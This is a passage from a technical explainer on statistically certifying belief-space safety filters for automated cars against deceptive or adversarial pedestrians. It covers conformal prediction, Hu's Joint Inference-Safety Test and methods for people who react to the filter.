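However, an opponent without access to a particular car's belief could still learn by trial and error which movements make that car less cautious too early, as the opponent at the simulated intersection learned to shift the forecast. A benchmark could use *Fail2Drive*'s paired format for the comparison suggested earlier, between a car that is given the opponent's type and one that has to infer it.

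### What tests with people would add

The failure rates in all these tests depend on the simulated people used. The belief-space planner's rate, for example, ranged from 0.5% with one simulated person to 36.4% with another. Tests with real people would help show which figure is closest to a car's failure rate on real roads.

A useful first step would be to replace the goal-seeker with a more realistic simulated pedestrian. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes one that, unlike the goal-seeker, was trained under human limits on what it can see, how often it makes decisions and how it can move. It reproduces ten documented features of how people cross roads, including when they set off and how they adjust on the way. If even this pedestrian often went outside the inferred bound, designers would know that ordinary hesitation is enough to violate the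 inference hypothesis.

Rahmani and colleagues point to a related problem with models trained on recorded traffic. These models learn how people acted around the car that was there, so they don't capture how people would act around a car that behaved differently, such as one with a new filter. Rahmani and colleagues suggest collecting data from automated cars that deliberately probe how people respond.

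People could also control the simulated person in place of the trained network and be paid whenever the car failed. Unlike the network, they would not see the car's belief, and the simulator could limit how quickly they changed speed. If they caused far fewer failures than the network, its 36.4% failure rate would look like an extreme case. They might also find tactics that the network missed, since it learned against one version of the car and caused surprisingly few failures in the fixed-bound planner.

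Such a study could be small and still be informative. If 30 people had 20 encounters each, a failure rate of 5.7% would produce about 34 failures in the 600 encounters and a rate of 36.4% would produce about 218, so the two rates would be easy to tell apart. But even 600 encounters without a failure would only suggest a rate below about 0.5%, and that conclusion would be weakened because encounters with the same person are not independent. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million encounters without a failure.

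## Certifying a permissive filter by statistical testing

The belief-space filter's guarantee depends on the inference hypothesis and on an exact safety value, which a neural network only approximates. Engineers could address both problems at once by running the finished filter through thousands of simulated encounters, counting the failures, and calculating how often it can fail in new encounters of the same kind.

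In June 2026, Hu used this approach to certify a belief-space filter without assuming that its inference is right. The statistics are sound, but encounters on the road may differ in kind from the simulated ones, especially if people adapt to the filter.

### From test results to a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a set of test results into a probability guarantee for the next one. Suppose a car's software predicts where pedestrians will walk, and engineers record the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions on each of 99 walks. The 90th smallest of these errors is, say, 0.8 metres. If the next walk comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than 0.8 metres.

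This calculation needs no model of how people walk, but the walks must be exchangeable, meaning that the old and new ones would be equally likely in any order. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 planner by Lindemann and colleagues that uses this method. The planner adds the calibrated error to its usual safety distance from each predicted position. The resulting guarantee holds only if people don't react to the car.

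To certify a whole filter, engineers can score each simulated run by its smallest safety margin. A run fails if that margin is negative. The certificate then depends on four numbers:

- N is the number of runs.
- k is the number of failures.
- v is the violation rate, the largest share of failures that the certificate allows.
- c is the confidence parameter, the accepted risk that the certificate is wrong.

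They must satisfy a binomial condition:

sum from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) × v^i × (1 − v)^(N − i) ≤ c

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were v. If that chance is tiny, a filter with failure rate v would almost certainly have failed more than k times, so engineers can rule out v and every higher rate.

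With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − v)^N. For 20,000 runs and a confidence parameter of 0.00001, the smallest v that satisfies the condition is about 0.058%, which certifies that the filter is safe in at least 99.94% of new runs. The 0.00001 is the risk that the 20,000 runs were unusually lucky, not the chance of a crash.

### Certifying a set that contains some failures

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, applied this condition to learned safe sets. They randomly sample starting situations from the set, simulate each one with the learned safety policy and count the failures.

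Lin and Bansal's earlier method could certify only a set in which no sampled run failed, so a few isolated errors in the network could force a designer to give up much of the set. Their newer method allows some failures but gives a slightly weaker certificate. In a nine-coordinate example where three simulated cars had to avoid each other, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set by about 45%. They used a confidence parameter of 10⁻¹⁶, which leaves practically no risk that a lucky sample made the set look safer than it was.

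Lin and Bansal also used the simulated outcomes to retrain the value network. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, they could not certify any set at 99.99% with the original network, but they could certify a sizeable one after retraining. None of these examples included an opponent, and they left worst-case disturbances to future work.

Hu first extended the method to beliefs by including the car's belief in each sampled starting situation, along with everyone's position and speed. The simulator ran each encounter for ten seconds, with the car using its filter and the person following a fixed adversarial policy trained with adversarial reinforcement learning. With a safety threshold of 0.1, 438 of 20,000 runs ended in failure, which certifies a safety level of 97.34%.

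In 475 of these runs, the inference failed, meaning that the person took an action outside the inferred control bound. Most of the failures came from this small group:

| Inference | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right throughout | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Wrong at some point | 475 | 338 | 71% |
| All runs | 20,000 | 438 | 2.2% |

More simulation would barely improve the certificate. A million runs with the same failure rate would still certify less than 97.8%, because the limit comes from the filter's failures, not a shortage of data.

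### Why a higher safety threshold is wasteful

Raising the safety threshold can strengthen the certificate by limiting the test to situations with a higher safety value. When Hu raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7, the certified level rose to 98.7%. But this also excluded every situation with a value between 0.1 and 0.7, including those in which the inference works well.

The safety value is a poor guide to where the inference will fail, because the belief-space calculation assumes the inference never fails. Suppose the inference is unreliable in 40 of 1,000 starting situations, spread evenly over all safety values. A threshold that excludes half of the 40 also excludes half of the other 960. The safe set shrinks by half, but 4% of the remaining situations are still unreliable. In Hu's test, a higher threshold did help, so the safety value was at least somewhat related to where the inference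 failed, but the threshold excluded many good situations for each bad one.

### The Joint Inference-Safety Test

Hu's alternative, the Joint Inference-Safety Test, directly excludes situations where inference is unreliable. It gives each joint state of positions, speeds and beliefs an inference score, which is zero or more if inference should be reliable from that state. The trusted inference region contains the joint states with an inference score of zero or more and a safety value at or above the threshold.

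In the crossing scene, the score comes from a classifier that predicts from the starting situation whether all the person's actions over the next ten seconds will stay inside the inferred bound. Hu trained it on a million random starting situations, labelling each one by simulating what happened next. Of another 200,000 situations, the classifier flagged 4.67% as unreliable and misclassified 0.92%. Modern trajectory predictors already output confidence estimates, and Hu suggests that designers could build a score from those instead.

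The test then works like the direct one:

1. Draw a random starting situation from the trusted inference region.
2. Simulate the encounter with the car's task policy, its filter and the opponent's policy.
3. Count a failure if the safety margin becomes negative at any point.
4. After N runs, use the binomial condition to find the violation rate and confidence that the results support.

If the result is too weak, the designer can accept a higher violation rate, raise the safety threshold or do more runs. Each new attempt adds to the risk of getting a lucky sample. Ten attempts, each with a confidence parameter of 0.00001, carry a total risk of at most 0.0001.

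If the four numbers satisfy the condition, Hu's theorem gives confidence of at least 1 − c that no more than a share v of the starting situations in the trusted inference region lead to a failure. The proof ranks runs from best to worst, as in the example of the 99 walks. A new run from the same region is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places, at least N − k of which are safe, so its average chance of being safe is at least (N − k)/(N + 1).

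That is an average over all the samples engineers might have drawn, and any one sample may be unrepresentative. Given the sample, the true safe share follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. The binomial condition sets the safety level low enough that the true share falls below it with probability at most c.

The proof doesn't require the inference to be right or the classifier to be accurate. The classifier only selects which situations are tested. An inaccurate classifier would let more failures through or reject situations needlessly, but the certificate would still be correct for whatever region the classifier produced.

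With the same threshold of 0.1 and another 20,000 runs, the number of failures fell from 438 to 107. This raises the certified safety level from 97.34% for the direct test to 99.21%. Hu found a consistent gain of one to two percentage points at low to moderate thresholds.

The inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 failed runs, so almost all the remaining failures are cases that the classifier missed. In the other six, the inference was right throughout, compared with 100 such failures in the direct test. A classifier that only removed inference errors should have left most of those 100 in place, so better avoidance of inference errors does not account for all of the improvement. Hu does not discuss this drop, but the situations the classifier rejects may also be difficult for other reasons, for example because the person starts close to the car.

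Hu also compared how often each version rejected situations at the same certified safety level. The new test rejected about as many situations as the classifier flagged (4.67%). The direct test needed a much higher safety threshold to reach the same level, so it rejected many more. By this measure, the trusted inference region makes the filter more permissive without weakening the certificate.

### What happens to the rejected situations

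At the start of an encounter on the road, the car checks whether it is in the trusted inference region. If so, it uses the belief-space filter. Otherwise, it either rejects the situation, which in a car with assisted driving means handing control back to the human driver, or switches to a more conservative filter that engineers have certified for that situation. It can repeat the check during encounters longer than ten seconds.

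The certificate does not cover safety after the classifier rejects a situation, which is where a guarantee is most needed. If the classifier rejects 4.67% of the situations in the direct test, the accepted situations account for about 0.5 percentage points of the 2.2% failure rate, and the rejected ones account for the other 1.7. By this rough calculation, the belief-space filter would fail in about 36% of the rejected situations.

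A fallback that failed in 10% of them would bring the overall failure rate to about 1%, less than half the rate without the check. That seems achievable, since the learned fixed-bound planner failed in 8.1% and 22.3% of trials with the two deceivers described earlier. But those trials weren't limited to the hardest situations, and a robotaxi has no human driver to take over. A repeated check could also reject a situation partway through an encounter, when the car has less room to stop.

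### An average over starting situations

A certified level of 99.21% means that up to 0.79% of accepted situations, or about one in 127, may lead to a failure. The certificate doesn't show which ones. The car could meet this level and still fail every time in a particular arrangement, such as when a person stands at a certain distance and the car's estimate of their type is uncertain, as long as that arrangement is rare in the test sample.

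Failures may be more common in traffic than in the simulator, because the engineers choose the simulator's distribution of starting situations and the distribution on real streets is different. Even if no accepted situation is more than ten times as common on the road as in the sample, the failure rate could be as high as 7.9%. Someone who wants to cause a failure can also wait for a dangerous situation, whereas an ordinary pedestrian has no reason to prefer one.

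Such a person would need to know where the weak spots are. Somebody with a copy of the software could look for them in simulation, which is also where Hu's opponent learned its tactics.

### One opponent's policy

The certificate also holds for only one opponent policy. Hu says so plainly, calling the guarantees distributional and not worst-case.

The same opponent also produced the labels for the inference score, which makes the dependence on it stronger than it first appears. The classifier's only input is the joint state at the start of an encounter. Suppose a person is standing at the roadside and the car's belief is evenly split. One opponent might walk steadily across, and the inference would be right throughout. Another might stand still for a second and then set off at 6 m/s, which is outside the inferred bound. Both encounters start in the same joint state, so they get the same score,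 which must be wrong for one of them. The classifier predicts the next ten seconds so accurately only because a single policy generated all the movements in its training data.

Hu replies that a strong adversary is still a useful test. An opponent trained to exploit the car creates dangerous encounters that strain both the filter and the inference. If the car meets a less aggressive road user, it should fail no more often than it did in the test, and probably less often.

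The earlier simulations partly support this, since the belief-space planner failed far less often with goal-seekers than with the confined deceiver. So the certificate may well be pessimistic for ordinary pedestrians. But an opponent's strength can depend on which car it faces, as the plain adversary's did.

The reply is weaker for someone equally hostile who deceives the car in a different way. The test opponent left the inferred bound in only 2.4% of the direct runs, but the car failed in 71% of the runs where it did. Suppose another deceiver, perhaps the rider who stands still and then dashes away, left the bound in 10% of accepted encounters. If the car failed just as often when that happened, about 7% of accepted encounters would end in failure, which is nine times the certified limit.

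The test opponent also could not learn about the trusted inference region, because its behaviour had to be fixed before Hu could train the classifier. A person facing the finished system, however, could look for accepted situations in which a deception still works.

Engineers could broaden the certificate by testing several opponents separately. If the filter reached 99.21% against each of them, the same figure would hold for any mixture of them, with slightly less confidence. Engineers could then train a new opponent against the whole certified system, including its acceptance check, and repeat the test. Each round would cover another tactic, but no number of rounds would provide a guarantee against every tactic, as an exact solution of the Isaacs equation does.

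### When people change because the filter changed

Hu's test assumes that using the filter doesn't change the distribution of encounters. This assumption fails if people learn from one encounter to the next, but it can hold if they only react within an encounter, because the simulated person already responds to the filtered car in every run. Drivers in the simulator study by Sagheb and colleagues changed how they treated a new car within a dozen encounters, so a certificate based on their first few encounters would soon have been out of date.

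Statisticians call this kind of change a distribution shift. It is especially hard to handle here because the car causes it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a circular problem in which the car's plan depends on how far people stray from its predictions, which in turn depends on the plan. If the car measures people's behaviour and then updates its plan, its measurements describe how people behaved under the old plan.

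Their answer is to change the plan gradually and leave room for people's reaction to each change. The car starts with a safety radius around each predicted position that is large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres. It drives many times with that radius, and conformal prediction gives the distance within which people stayed on 90% of occasions, say 0.8 metres. Moving straight to 0.8 metres would be unsafe, because a car that drives closer to people will make them move differently. The next radius therefore includes an allowance:

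next radius = measured distance + G × (change in radius)

G is the largest distance a person's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. If G is 0.5, the next radius is 1.2 metres. This is a fall of 0.8 metres from the previous radius of 2 metres, so the allowance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 metres. Adding the allowance to the measured 0.8 metres gives 1.2 metres. The car then drives with the new radius, measures again and repeats the calculation.

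If G is below 1 and the planner can find a path that respects the new radius, each round keeps the chosen safety level with high confidence. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues must assume that people's movements change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the car's actions, and that the car's plan changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the radius. They also need a known safe radius for the first round.

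In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away as the car approached, but the car's predictor ignored this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was for the pedestrian to stay inside the predicted region in 90% of them. With the allowance, the region's radius settled at about 0.78 metres and every round met the target. Without it, almost every pedestrian left the region in the early rounds. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and nearly every pedestrian left that region too.

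In a second test, a drone flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, but none of the methods compared had a collision, even those without an allowance. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so this test provides little evidence about people who don't cooperate.

### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, take a simpler approach to the same problem. Their car calibrates its predictions, drives with the new safety distances, collects fresh data and calibrates again, with some smoothing between rounds. It repeats this until the distances no longer change much. Their guarantee applies only once the distances have settled. To prove that they will settle, the paper assumes that each round's reaction is smaller than the change that caused it.

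They compared four methods in simulation, with 200 test runs for each number of vehicles:

| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Trips completed | Collisions, three vehicles | Trips completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No allowance for prediction errors | 43% | 57% | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| One calibration, as in Lindemann and colleagues | 0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
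| Repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% | 97% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating only once made the predicted regions too large with two vehicles and too small with three. With two vehicles, only 0.3% of actual positions fell outside the regions, when the target allowed 15%, and the car was too cautious and sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, 40.4% fell outside, when the target allowed 10%. Repeated calibration cut this to 11%, and also retraining the predictor cut it to 7.1%. The differences in collisions are mostly too small to rank the calibrated methods, since 1.5% of 200 runs is three runs.

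In the three-vehicle test, the version without retraining appeared to settle after four rounds, but its safety distances began to change again when Binny and Dixit let it continue. The resting point was unstable, so a car that had stopped recalibrating there would have relied on a balance that a small disturbance could upset.

Hu names both of these methods as possible ways to extend the Joint Inference-Safety Test. They suit people who adjust smoothly, such as a pedestrian who gives an approaching car a little more room, but a deceiver may change abruptly. For example, someone who crosses normally in front of a cautious car might switch to standing still and then dashing once the filter starts to rely on its belief. A small change in the filter would then cause a change in behaviour too large for any modest value of G to cover. The filter can also change abruptly, since it drops a type as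 soon as its probability falls below the threshold.

Engineers could still catch some of these problems by introducing the filter gradually. They could start with a probability threshold of zero, which is the same as a fixed bound, then raise it in small steps and check after each one whether people go outside the inferred bound more often.

### Later work on reactive surroundings

In June 2026, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues extended their method to control barrier functions in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. In one of their examples, a calibrated margin makes a controller dangerous. The controller's model has the effect of its actions backwards, so actions meant to move the system away from danger move it closer. The policy that collected the data happened to push in the harmless direction, so it was always safe. The margin was calibrated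 on accurate data from that policy, but a controller that uses it pushes toward danger near the boundary, and a larger margin makes it push harder.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Cherenson and Panagou (2026), applies a similar allowance to teams of cooperating robots. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe. It can do this because the change in the system's own choice of actions is known in advance. The response of the system's surroundings is unknown, and if they shift, engineers may have to recalibrate or accept a weaker guarantee.

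If people's reactions can't be bounded, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its prediction regions as errors occur. But Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that this generally gives no probability guarantee for a controller. Correcting the average error over a long period is also of limited use if one of those errors causes a collision.

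*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves a more basic limit. It studies predictors that change the data they will later face, where a number L measures how strongly the data react to a change in the predictor. The paper's guarantee applies once repeated retraining has reached a stable point. If L is below 1, a useful guarantee is possible, but the amount of data it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with the case where the data do not react (L = 0), it needs four times as much data when L is 0.5 and a hundred times as much when L is 0.9.

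If L is 1 or more, no finite amount of data can guarantee both the chosen coverage and a useful prediction in every environment of that kind. Two environments can produce nearly identical data and still settle in opposite places, because the reaction magnifies a tiny difference between them. A particular street may be easier than the worst case in this proof, but a larger sample alone would not give engineers the guarantee. They would also need to know something about how people there react.

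L tends to be large when people can easily change their behaviour, and hiding an intention can take very little effort, as in the example of the two destinations. Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that, above the limit, more data won't help and the remedy is to weaken the reaction. For a belief-space filter, this could mean lowering the probability threshold so that a person gains less by misleading the car, but this would sacrifice some of the permissiveness that the certificate was meant to protect.
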